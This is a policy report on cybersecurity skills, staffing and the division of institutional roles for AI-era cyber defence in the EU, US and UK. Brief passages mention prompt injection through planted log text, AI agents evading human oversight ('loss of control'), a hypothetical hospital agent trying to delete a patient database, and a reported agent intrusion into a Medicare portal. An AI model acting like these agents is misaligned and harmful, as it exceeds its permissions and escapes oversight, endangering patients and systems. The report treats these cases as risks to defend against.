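The Cyber Resilience Act will require manufacturers to fix vulnerabilities in the open-source components of their products, but a fix protects a hospital's monitors only after a technician there installs it. Most government training and hiring plans are for security professionals and do little for technicians like this one.

### Analysts, evaluators and technicians

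Suppose a hospital group has two security analysts, who watch for intrusions and decide which updates are urgent, and a few technicians, who install the updates. The analysts can assess 30 urgent updates a week and the technicians can install 25. After a course on AI tools, the analysts can assess 60, but the technicians can still install only 25. The group therefore gains only if the analysts now choose more important updates for them to install.

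People who evaluate frontier models have a different job, which includes building cyber ranges, writing scaffolds and judging whether a model's score reflects ability or luck. A good evaluator and a good hospital analyst may know little about each other's work. The analyst, for example, may have to find an hour when a ward can spare its monitors, which the evaluator may never have done.

| Staff | What they need most | Main measures |
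|---|---|---|
| Security analysts | Practice in using AI tools and checking their output | EU training modules, US Tech Force |
| Model evaluators | Machine learning, hacking and statistics | EU evaluation capacity, planned for 2027 |
| Technicians and other operators | Time, spare equipment and authority to install updates | Guidance and free basic courses |

Executive Order 14409 misses one of these groups. Section 2(c) directs CISA to make it easier for rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities to get security tools, but the order's only hiring measure, section 2(f), supplies staff to federal agencies. A rural hospital could therefore get access to a powerful model without having staff to run it.

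### What a skills framework does

A *skills framework* lists the jobs in a field and the tasks, skills and knowledge each one involves. Employers use it to write job adverts, and colleges use it to design courses. ENISA's *European Cybersecurity Skills Framework (ECSF)*, first presented in September 2022, has 12 role profiles. ISC2 (2025), an association that sells security certifications, reports that 16 EU member states use it in some form. One consulting firm told ISC2 that the framework helps it avoid advertising for one person who can do everything.

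One of the 12 profiles is the cyber incident responder, who deals with attacks as they happen. ENISA has not finished revising the framework, so the last column below only illustrates what the revision might add.

| Part of the profile | Now | With AI added |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Analyse and contain incidents | Decide which actions an AI agent may take alone, and review them afterwards |
| Skill | Analyse log files | Check an AI summary against the original logs |
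| Knowledge | How attackers break in | How text planted in a log can mislead the model that reads it |

A college could turn the second row into an exercise by putting a mistake in an AI summary and seeing which students find it.

According to ISC2, an ENISA study found that the framework could cover AI without fundamental changes, by adding AI skills to existing roles. In July 2026 the European Commission also asked ENISA to define new roles "where necessary". The model evaluator is an obvious candidate, because the closest existing profile, the penetration tester, covers breaking into systems but not measuring how well a model does it.

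The revision will also add levels of proficiency, so employers can tell a beginner from an expert. ENISA planned a public consultation for the end of 2026, and the programme of its *European Cybersecurity Skills Conference 2026* (2026) still described the revision as ongoing in November. The final version is therefore unlikely to appear before 2027, more than four years after the first.

The American equivalent is the NICE Workforce Framework for Cybersecurity, which divides the field into 41 work roles, with 942 tasks and 538 skills (NIST, 2025). It treats protecting AI systems and using AI for security as separate subjects (NIST, 2024). NIST has since published a list of knowledge and skills for protecting AI systems, while it gradually adds tasks for using AI to existing roles. An analyst who wants to learn to use AI well may therefore get less help from the framework than an engineer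 who has to protect a chatbot. But NIST revises its framework more often and in smaller steps than ENISA, most recently in *NICE Framework Components v2.2.0* (2026).

### Courses in Europe and Britain

The European Commission set up the Cybersecurity Skills Academy in 2023 to coordinate courses that colleges, companies and public bodies already run, and to collect pledges of new ones. The academy's network linking industry and education had 47 academic members in 2026, according to the Commission's *New commitments for the Cybersecurity Skills Academy* (2026).

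Under the July Action Plan, the Commission, member states and industry are to develop modules that teach security professionals to use AI. The Commission promised the modules for the last quarter of 2026 but set no budget or number of places. It is unclear whether any had appeared by early December. The number of places matters because putting a module online doesn't train staff unless their employers give them time to take it.

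The EU may also start to certify skills. The European Parliament's *Cybersecurity Act 2*, a summary of a proposed law, describes EU-wide schemes for attesting what a security worker can do. A Portuguese hospital could then compare applicants from Portugal and Poland more easily. According to the EU's Digital Skills and Jobs Platform, 76% of employees in cybersecurity-related roles have no formal qualification or certified training. Many of them may have learned to do their jobs well through experience, but a new employer cannot easily verify their skills.

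*Cybersecurity roles and skills for NIS2 Essential and Important Entities* (Bortolaso, 2025) describes an ENISA guide for ordinary operators that translates the duties in NIS2 into tasks for particular roles. NERO (2026), an EU-backed project, offers small companies free modules on subjects such as social engineering (tricking people into giving away access). These courses could well prevent some break-ins, but they don't give a technician a spare patient monitor for testing updates, or permission to restart the one beside a patient's bed. Several small utilities would probably benefit more from sharing a technician than from another course.

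Britain's largest recent programme, TechFirst, covers technology in general. The government announced it in June 2025 with £187 million in funding. This included about £97 million for around 1,000 undergraduate scholarships a year and £48 million for research students, including extra funding for 500 doctoral students. Another £24 million was to reach a million school pupils over three years. Some of these students may become the evaluators that AISI needs, but an undergraduate who started in autumn 2026 will not graduate until 2029 at the earliest. TechFirst does even less to help council technicians with a backlog of updates to install this winter.

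### The US Tech Force

Section 2(f) of the order gave the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the federal government's human resources agency, 60 days to expand hiring for the Information Cybersecurity Specialist role in the US Tech Force. This programme brings technologists into government for two years, and OPM had already opened the role in April.

OPM launched the Tech Force in December 2025 and wanted 1,000 people in the first cohort. LawAI's *US Tech Force* says the programme can skip some of the usual steps in federal hiring, which otherwise takes about 100 days. Even so, FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026) reports that only about 10 people had started work in May and about 60 by June. The number had reached about 500 by mid-November.

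The programme has added roughly 90 people a month since June. At that rate, it would reach 1,000 in spring 2027, though OPM's director, Scott Kupor, was still aiming for the end of 2026. The total also includes software engineers, data scientists and product managers, so the number of security specialists is smaller. In December OPM began looking for engineers who could use AI to find weaknesses in federal systems and build new protections (Curi, 2026, *The Trump administration is recruiting AI engineers to defend federal systems*).

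Even 1,000 recruits would replace only about 5% of the technical staff the government has lost. Alms (2026), in *OPM seeks cybersecurity talent to join Tech Force*, reports that the administration had pushed out more than 19,500 technology, data and cyber workers. Because the terms last two years, OPM would also have to hire about 500 people a year to keep the number at 1,000.

Alms also describes a concern about managers who are on leave from private companies. More than 20 companies support the programme and can nominate their employees to manage Tech Force staff. A manager who expects to return to a software supplier might see a list of flaws in a competitor's product, or help decide whether an agency should replace their employer's product. OPM could reduce this risk by keeping these managers away from decisions about their employer and its competitors.

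### CISA's staff and the size of the shortage

CISA lost almost a third of its staff in the first half of 2025. Utility Dive counts at least 998 people who quit, were laid off or moved elsewhere, including 65 whom the administration forced to move to other agencies. One employee told Cybersecurity Dive that about 2,200 remained.

In January 2026 CISA's acting director, Madhu Gottumukkala, said, "we have the staff that we need." Two months later the next acting director, Nick Andersen, announced plans to hire more than 300 people. The size of CISA's shortage depends on how many staff one thinks it needs. The staffing levels in the table come from MeriTalk and Daily Security Review's *CISA Faces $700M More Cuts as Mullin Signals Restructure*.

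| Benchmark | Staff | Shortage with 2,200 in post |
|---|---|---|
| Full-time staff in the 2025 budget | 3,732 | 1,532 |
| Authorised capacity | 3,400 | 1,200 |
| Homeland Security secretary's target, June 2026 | 2,800 | 600 |
| White House budget proposal for 2026 | 2,649 | 449 |
| Gottumukkala's view, January 2026 | current staff | 0 |

By September CISA had found about 250 prospective hires, but they were still waiting for security clearance (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says*). If all of them start and nobody else leaves, the agency will have about 2,450 staff, 350 below the secretary's target. Andersen was giving priority to operational teams and regional staff. Regional staff matter most to small operators because they advise local utilities and hospitals directly.

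According to the Office of Rep. Walkinshaw (2026), the secretary expected rebuilding to take about 12 months after the Senate confirmed a permanent director. Andersen was still acting director in September, so on that schedule the work will continue until at least autumn 2027. New staff also cannot immediately replace people who knew which engineer to ring at a particular power company. Democratic members of Congress asked the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes, to study the effect of the cuts. They said little was known about how CISA had replaced the lost knowledge (Greig, *Lawmakers call for investigation into impact of CISA staffing cuts*, 2026).

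National estimates of the skills gap have the same problem as the CISA figures. For 2023, ISC2 put the British shortage at about 73,000 people, while research for the UK government estimated a shortfall of about 11,200 a year. ISC2's method relies heavily on how many staff organisations say they need, while the government research compared expected demand with the number of people entering and leaving the profession. Training more analysts would not help a manager who needs three more but has no budget to hire them.

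Almost nine in ten professionals in ISC2's research said their team had a skills gap. This is good evidence that teams want more skills, but poor evidence of how many people a country should train. A team can have a skills gap even when every post is filled, and ISC2 earns money from training and certification.

### Do AI tools make analysts better?

Microsoft has run randomised trials of Security Copilot, its AI assistant for analysts. Microsoft gave the assistant to some of the participants, who all came from outside the company. Every participant investigated a simulated attack by summarising the incident, analysing a suspicious script, writing a report and choosing a response. Experienced professionals with the assistant were 22% faster and 7% more accurate than those without it. Beginners with the assistant were 26% faster and 44% more accurate than those without it.

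Microsoft sells the assistant and chose tasks that it was designed to help with, so the gains in everyday work may be smaller. A later Microsoft study of customers' real operations found that adopting the assistant was associated with a 30% fall in the average time to resolve an incident. That study was not randomised, and companies that buy an AI assistant may be improving their security in other ways too. Both studies used models much weaker than those of late 2026. Today's agents would probably save more time, but they can also act on a network, so an analyst who trusts a wrong answer could do more damage.

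The trials provide little evidence of how much training adds, because they compared people with and without a tool. The hacking competition in which poor prompting held human players back is more relevant, because it suggests that people can fail to use much of a model's ability and that a short course could help them use more of it. The Commission could test this by giving its new modules to half of a group of analysts first and comparing how many planted intrusions each half finds.

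### Courses that go out of date

AISI estimated in February 2026 that the length of hacking tasks AI models can handle grows almost sixfold in a year. A college that spends six months designing a course on a particular AI tool and six more teaching it may find that the tool is no longer used by the time its students graduate.

This is a good argument against long courses on particular products, but a much weaker one against teaching people how a network works, what normal traffic looks like and how to check a claim against the evidence. The attacks of late 2026 mostly used old weaknesses, so defenders with long-established skills would have stopped many of them. Colleges could teach these lasting skills in full courses and cover the tools in short modules that they rewrite every few months. Frameworks also stay current longer if they name tasks, such as checking an AI agent's actions, rather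 than tools.

### The disappearing junior job

New analysts traditionally spend a year or two sorting alerts, most of them false. The work is dull, but it teaches them what normal network activity looks like. AI can now do much of this sorting. If employers stop hiring beginners, they will save money at first and later run short of experienced people who can tell when the AI is wrong.

There is some evidence of this in other fields. In 2025, Stanford economists studying American payroll records found a 13% relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. They did not look at security analysts separately, and other economists have argued that higher interest rates and earlier over-hiring explain part of the fall.

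Plenty of people want to start a career in cybersecurity. The Pentagon closed applications for its cyber apprenticeships early after more than 15,000 people applied (Graham, 2026, *Pentagon closes cyber apprenticeship applications early after receiving over 15,000*). Beginners lack places to gain experience, and a campaign to attract more of them would only increase the number waiting for one.

OPM aims for at least 33% of new hires from outside government to be early in their careers, according to Newhouse (2026), in *OPM tells agencies to put tech recruiting at the center*. That creates jobs, but the people in them still need work they can learn from. An employer could have beginners sort a sample of alerts before seeing the AI's answer, then discuss the differences with a senior colleague. This takes some time, but it also checks the AI. Beginners' large gains in Microsoft's trials suggest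 that a junior analyst with an AI assistant can be useful quite early, which makes the time easier to justify.

### Public pay

OPM advertised Tech Force salaries of roughly $150,000 to $200,000. That is high for government, but AI companies pay their best security engineers far more. Critics of public training programmes say that a government may pay for someone's training and then lose them to a bank. The country loses less than the agency does, since banks also need defending, but a water utility that loses its only analyst has nobody left to do that work.

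Pay explains only part of the hiring difficulty. The 250 people waiting to join CISA had evidently accepted the salary but were held up by the clearance process. FedScoop quotes Dawn Zimmer, the Energy Department's chief information officer, as saying that bringing Tech Force recruits on board takes a long time even after the programme has found them. Speeding up clearance would cost much less than matching private salaries, and could start with jobs that don't involve secret material.

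Evaluators are the hardest group to hire this way, because the few people qualified for the job can also work for the developers whose models they would test. Governments could share them between institutes or second them from universities for particular evaluations. Technicians are the easiest. A local hospital competes for them with other local employers, not with OpenAI, so a modest rise in pay might keep someone who already knows which machines can be restarted and when.

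## Which institution is responsible for what

A hospital that wants to try a new AI model, report a flaw or train its staff may have to approach a different public body for each task, and the right body depends on the country. In the table, a role is *binding* if the organisations it concerns must obey, *voluntary* if they may decline to take part, and *advisory* if the body only gives guidance. "None named" means the main policy documents do not assign the task to any institution.

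| | European Union | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | AI Office: binding | NSA, with CAISI also testing: voluntary | AISI: voluntary |
| Early access | European Commission, with ENISA: advisory | Treasury, with the NSA and CISA: voluntary | None named |
| Testing environments | ENISA and the JRC: voluntary | CISA and the NSA: advisory | AISI: advisory |
| Vulnerability handling | ENISA and national response teams: binding on manufacturers for exploited flaws, otherwise advisory | CISA: binding on civilian federal agencies. Treasury: voluntary for companies | NCSC: advisory |
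| Open-source security | ENISA: voluntary | None named (the White House budget office only looks for grants) | None named |
| Skills | European Commission (courses): voluntary. ENISA (skills framework): advisory | OPM (federal hiring): voluntary. NIST (skills framework): advisory | None named (central government funds TechFirst: voluntary) |

Only three of the 18 cells contain binding roles, and one of these, CISA's, covers only federal agencies. The American entry for testing environments dates from October 2026, when CISA and the NSA led guidance urging developers to strengthen the barriers around models under test, according to CyberScoop's *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (2026).

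### NSA or CAISI

CAISI already had testing agreements with developers when President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, but the order made the director of the NSA responsible for deciding which models are covered. The NSA knows secret attack methods and has the cleared staff and secure buildings to start classified work quickly. CAISI is part of NIST, whose speciality is writing methods that other laboratories can repeat. Writing such methods takes longer, but a company or a foreign government can then check the result without trusting an intelligence agency.

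The NSA must also help the same companies with security. According to the Congressional Research Service, a presidential memorandum of 5 June directs the NSA, the Department of Defense, the Department of Energy and the Director of National Intelligence to help industry protect data centres and advanced AI. A developer could therefore get security advice from the agency that decides whether its model is covered. Engineers on both sides would get to know each other, but the developer might hesitate to admit a weakness to its assessor.

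CAISI currently offers few of the advantages of a standards body. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that CAISI has stopped publishing its research. Members of Congress began asking why in August, a few weeks after CAISI and AISI released their joint assessment of Kimi K3. CAISI's leadership has also changed repeatedly. One director left within days of being appointed in April. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that the next director, Fall, resigned in July after three months and that NIST's director became acting head.

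Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, describes a plan for three senior CAISI officials to report to the National Cyber Director and the president's science adviser. According to the Associated Press story published by ABC News, some critics worry that closer ties to the White House could politicise decisions and that officials might alter or mute findings to suit the industry. Others hope these ties will bring the centre more prominence and money. Congress could increase the centre's funding without changing who approves its findings.

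A sensible division would leave classified tests to the NSA and have CAISI publish methods and results for everything that doesn't need to be secret. This would partly answer the objection that the NSA both sets the threshold and applies it, because CAISI could notice when its results disagreed with the NSA's. But the division would work only if CAISI could publish without White House approval.

### AI Office or ENISA

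In the EU, the AI Office supervises AI developers, while ENISA helps the organisations that must defend themselves against cyberattacks. Their expertise overlaps, since most of the AI Office's safety staff have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity, according to Agence Europe. But ENISA knows more about how power companies and hospitals run their networks.

The AI Office can demand documents from developers, so it does not have to rely on their voluntary cooperation. But a company that fears a fine may tell a regulator only what the law requires. ENISA cannot fine AI developers, so they can more safely raise early concerns about a model with it. The two bodies are not fully separate, however, because ENISA also supports the Commission department that the AI Office belongs to. A developer would reasonably want to know what confidential information ENISA may pass on.

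A body that only gives advice can also act sooner. CERT-EU published advice on AI-assisted discovery on 21 April, two weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The AI Office had to wait until August for its powers.

With this division, a warning about a model may not reach the people who need it. In Britain, AISI published the Zero Energy results and, on the same day, the NCSC told organisations what to do. The European Commission expects its planned evaluation capacity to produce early warnings, but its Action Plan does not name a body to turn them into advice for hospitals. ENISA could do this well if the AI Office had to share urgent findings with it.

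### The US Treasury as coordinator

The Treasury, the NSA and CISA share responsibility for both the clearinghouse and the voluntary framework for developers, according to heise online's *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else*. The Congressional Research Service lists the Treasury first among the agencies for both. This overlap could help, since officials who have seen what a new model can find would know what kind of reports to expect.

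The Treasury has long been the lead federal agency for the security of the financial sector. Large banks have engineers who can act on a warning the same day, and the Treasury already has contacts at these banks. This probably helped the administration announce the clearinghouse within six weeks of the order. The Treasury has no comparable contacts among water utilities or open-source software maintainers.

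Treasury officials are used to handling secrets about sanctions and money laundering, although intruders have repeatedly broken into the department's systems. Earning banks' trust is harder, because the Treasury also houses the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks. A bank that reports a flaw to one part of the department may wonder whether its supervisor will hear of it. The Treasury was a reasonable first home for the clearinghouse, but CISA would be a better permanent one once it has rebuilt its staff, because it has contacts in every sector and does not supervise banks.

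### The British package of 12 October 2026

The Cabinet Office, which coordinates British government departments, announced the October package together with AISI, the NCSC and the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS). The package covers changes to the law, preparation for incidents involving AI agents, and the use of AI to defend government systems.

In *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*, Woollacott (2026) reported that the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill was in the House of Lords. The bill tightens the rules for essential services such as health, energy and water, extends them to data centres and companies that manage other organisations' IT, and requires serious attacks to be reported within 24 hours. In *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*, Muncaster (2026) expected the bill to be amended to cover AI. The Cabinet Office promised only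 to "explore" strengthening the bill and the wider regime, including against loss of control, in which an autonomous AI system evades human oversight.

Ministers also want organisations to report *near misses*. For example, an AI agent in a hospital might try to delete a patient database and fail only because its account lacks permission. No attack has succeeded, so the 24-hour rule might not apply, but a report could prevent an accident at another hospital that has given the same agent more permissions.

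It matters who receives such reports. In American aviation, pilots send them to NASA instead of the regulator that could take away their licences. The NCSC could play a similar role in Britain, since it advises organisations and does not fine them. Compulsory reporting has a different advantage in that it produces statistics. Japan has monthly counts of data breaches, for example, because the law requires businesses to report serious leaks.

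An organisation also has to notice an incident before it can report it. Carla Baker of the security company Palo Alto Networks told Muncaster that reporting rules must be combined with oversight of agents as they run. She cited an OpenAI agent whose intrusion into a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, went undiscovered for months. A 24-hour reporting deadline that starts at discovery would not have shortened that delay.

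**Incident response.** DCMS, the NCSC and AISI are to work out how to respond to and contain incidents involving AI agents. The Cabinet Office warned that such incidents could unfold faster and spread more widely than the emergencies governments usually plan for. The NCSC knows how to isolate infected machines and get services running again. AISI can help predict what an agent will try next. If the agent runs on a commercial model, the model's developer may be able to shut the agent down.

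The announcement does not specify who would be in charge or whether anyone could order a developer to act. Richard Wainwright of Okta, which sells identity checks, wanted ministers to consider including "kill switches" in the bill. An order to the developer would not stop an agent running on an open-weight model, so the plan also needs someone with authority to disconnect the affected networks.

**AI in government defence.** The AI, cyber and security ministers will jointly lead the use of frontier models to find weaknesses in government systems. This work builds on the two pilots described earlier and on internal events run by the Government Cyber Coordination Centre, in which staff used AI to find more than 400 flaws and then fixed them. The security minister, Dan Jarvis, also leads a wider programme against cyberattacks, including those that use AI.

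The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the government's central monitoring service had helped cut the time departments take to fix known weaknesses from 50 days to eight. If the figures cover similar weaknesses, each one is now open to attackers for 84% less time. Narayan credited the monitoring service rather than the new AI pilots, which suggests that a central body can speed up repairs even without frontier models.

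AISI's role in the package was to evaluate the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, and it will help shape technical standards. The government also promised to support *AI verification*, which means checking developers' claims about how they built and tested their systems, but left the details for later.

Narayan warned in October that a major attack on Britain was "likely, if not inevitable". By the end of November, attackers had hit the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays state benefits. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, said the attack's speed and nature suggested the use of AI tools, though investigations were continuing (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). He asked the Cabinet Secretary, Britain's most senior civil servant, to commission a rapid review of every department's defences.

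The attack also drew attention to a gap in the bill, which imposes duties on hospitals and water companies but not on government services generally. The government promised an amendment committing it to review whether the rules should cover those services too. That is a weak response to a successful attack on a department that millions of people rely on for their income. The government could instruct its own departments to follow the 24-hour reporting rule now, while it reviews the rest of the rules.

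### What financial supervisors ask of banks

Supervisors could already enforce strict cybersecurity rules on banks when Mythos appeared. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied since January 2025 to banks, insurers, investment firms and other financial companies. In July 2026 the European Commission called on these companies to patch faster, even in complex systems, and to prepare for larger and more frequent AI-powered attacks. It also told member states to consider the risks of advanced AI in their supervision.

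The Action Plan does not change DORA, but supervisors can pursue most of these aims under the existing rules. Firms must scan the systems behind their critical functions for vulnerabilities at least once a week and set their own deadlines for installing patches. A supervisor can object if a bank's deadline is too long, but DORA has no equivalent of CISA's three-day limit. A bank must notify its supervisor of a major incident within four hours of classing it as major, and no later than 24 hours after learning of it.

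DORA's most demanding test looks too infrequent for the present pace of AI. Firms that supervisors select must have testers imitate real attackers on their live systems at least every three years. AISI estimated in February that the length of hacking tasks that models can handle doubles every 4.7 months. If that rate held, the length would grow about 200-fold over a three-year gap between tests. Supervisors can already ask a firm to test more often, so they could correct this without a new law.

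DORA also lets European supervisors oversee technology companies that the financial system depends on. Their first list of these companies, from November 2025, named 19 providers, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. It did not include Anthropic or OpenAI. If many banks come to rely on one developer's model to detect intrusions, a fault in that model or a sudden loss of access could affect them all at once. Supervisors would then have good reason to add the developer to the list.

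American practice has been less specific. New York's financial regulator, for example, let each firm decide whether to fix flaws faster. Internationally, the US Treasury and the Bank of England chair a G7 group on cybersecurity in finance. The group issued a statement on AI in September 2025 but set no requirements.

### The network of AI institutes, the G7 and the G20

The main forum for government evaluators is the Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which AISI coordinates. It grew out of a group of AI safety institutes that nine countries and the EU formed in 2024, and it includes the AI Office and CAISI. Members compare methods, because they need common ones to compare one another's results, and they sometimes run tests together. In a 2025 exercise on AI agents, Singapore led the work on data leaks and fraud, and Britain led on cybersecurity.

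The network cannot make a developer or a government share a model. Muncaster reports that the Trump administration had blocked testing bodies outside the United States from accessing frontier models before AISI resumed testing them in October. According to the Cabinet Office, the new evaluations followed work with developers and the US government. AISI therefore depends on both the US government's consent and companies' cooperation. A written agreement between the British and US governments would make its access more secure than membership of the network does.

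The European Commission wants the G7 to cooperate on standards for AI models and their evaluation, and has invited G7 members to help secure open-source software and update how they handle vulnerabilities. It also plans closer exchanges with NATO, which is setting up a centre of excellence on AI, but none of these efforts assigns a duty to any country.

Britain will hold the presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, in 2027. Burnham wants the G20 to agree a "Manchester Compact", under which people could detect and stop an AI system that goes wrong, developers would disclose risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts could check how developers manage risks, and AI would stay out of the hands of bad actors. AISI was due to publish proposed standards before the G20 meeting in Miami.

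A G20 agreement will be harder to reach than a G7 agreement, but it could achieve more because China is in the G20 and not the G7, and Chinese companies release the best open-weight models. Attackers download open-weight models, which G7 rules for closed models could leave unaffected.

### Tasks that nobody clearly owns

The Commission says that installing patches is "of utmost urgency", but its Action Plan leaves the task to member states working through existing networks, with ENISA's support. Unlike the testing platform or the open-source campaign, this work has no lead body and no deadline. The nearest formal commitment, to update vulnerability management, is shared by the Commission, member states, ENISA and industry, so each could blame the others if hospitals are patching no faster in a year. ENISA could at least measure how long critical operators take to install urgent updates and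 publish the results by sector.

In the United States, too many bodies deal with infrastructure operators. CISA has traditionally done this work, and the Treasury now runs the clearinghouse. In early October Trump announced a *Super Intelligence Force* to coordinate federal engagement with infrastructure organisations, AI companies and civil society. Geller (2026), in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*, found no sign of CISA in the force. If the three send a power company conflicting requests, it has no obvious way to know which to follow.

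Protecting AI developers is also a shared task, which the June memorandum divides among four departments and agencies. CyberScoop's *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (2026) describes a proposal to make AI a critical infrastructure sector with CISA as its lead agency. Developers would get federal services and a single point of contact. Unless CISA got more staff, developers with their own security teams would compete for its attention with small utilities that have none.

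According to ABC News, the administration has not explained how it will monitor whether companies keep the promises they made at the White House in September. The companies' auditors will report to the companies. CAISI could check the public parts of each promise, but nobody has asked it to.

### Mandates without enough staff

The AI Office has the strongest legal powers of any evaluator in the table, but only about 40 of its 140 staff work on AI safety. Suppose developers send it 40 Model Reports a year and reviewing each takes two people three weeks. The reviews would take 240 of the roughly 1,760 person-weeks that 40 people can work in a year. If a full test of one model takes eight people three months, or about 104 person-weeks, the office would have time left for 14 tests. It could review every report but test only about a third of the models itself, even if these 40 people did nothing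 else.

CAISI has an annual budget of $10 million, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to ABC News. If each expert costs $250,000 a year, that would pay for 40 people and leave nothing for computing. CAISI's small budget strengthens the practical case for the NSA, which has far more money and staff. But the budget is a funding choice and does not show that a standards body is unsuited to the work.

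In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) told an audience in October that AISI has more than a hundred technical experts. Ministers have since required these experts to help plan for incidents involving AI agents, draft international standards and assist other countries, while continuing to test new models. The November Budget provided another £500 million for AI-powered defences, frontier AI testing and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils. The government did not say how much of this AISI would receive.

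ENISA has a part in six of the Action Plan's nine key actions and in the revision of the skills framework. The plan gives it no additional staff or budget. The Commission cites €200 million for research on AI and cybersecurity by the end of the current EU budget, but research grants do not pay for the staff needed to run a testing platform or respond to software maintainers.

Executive Order 14409 likewise relies on money that agencies already have. The Congressional Research Service found that the Treasury had not specifically requested money for the clearinghouse in its 2027 budget, and that funding for the expanded tools for states and local authorities was also unclear. A funding shortage would affect rural hospitals and local utilities first, because they depend on those tools, while a large bank can pay for its own.
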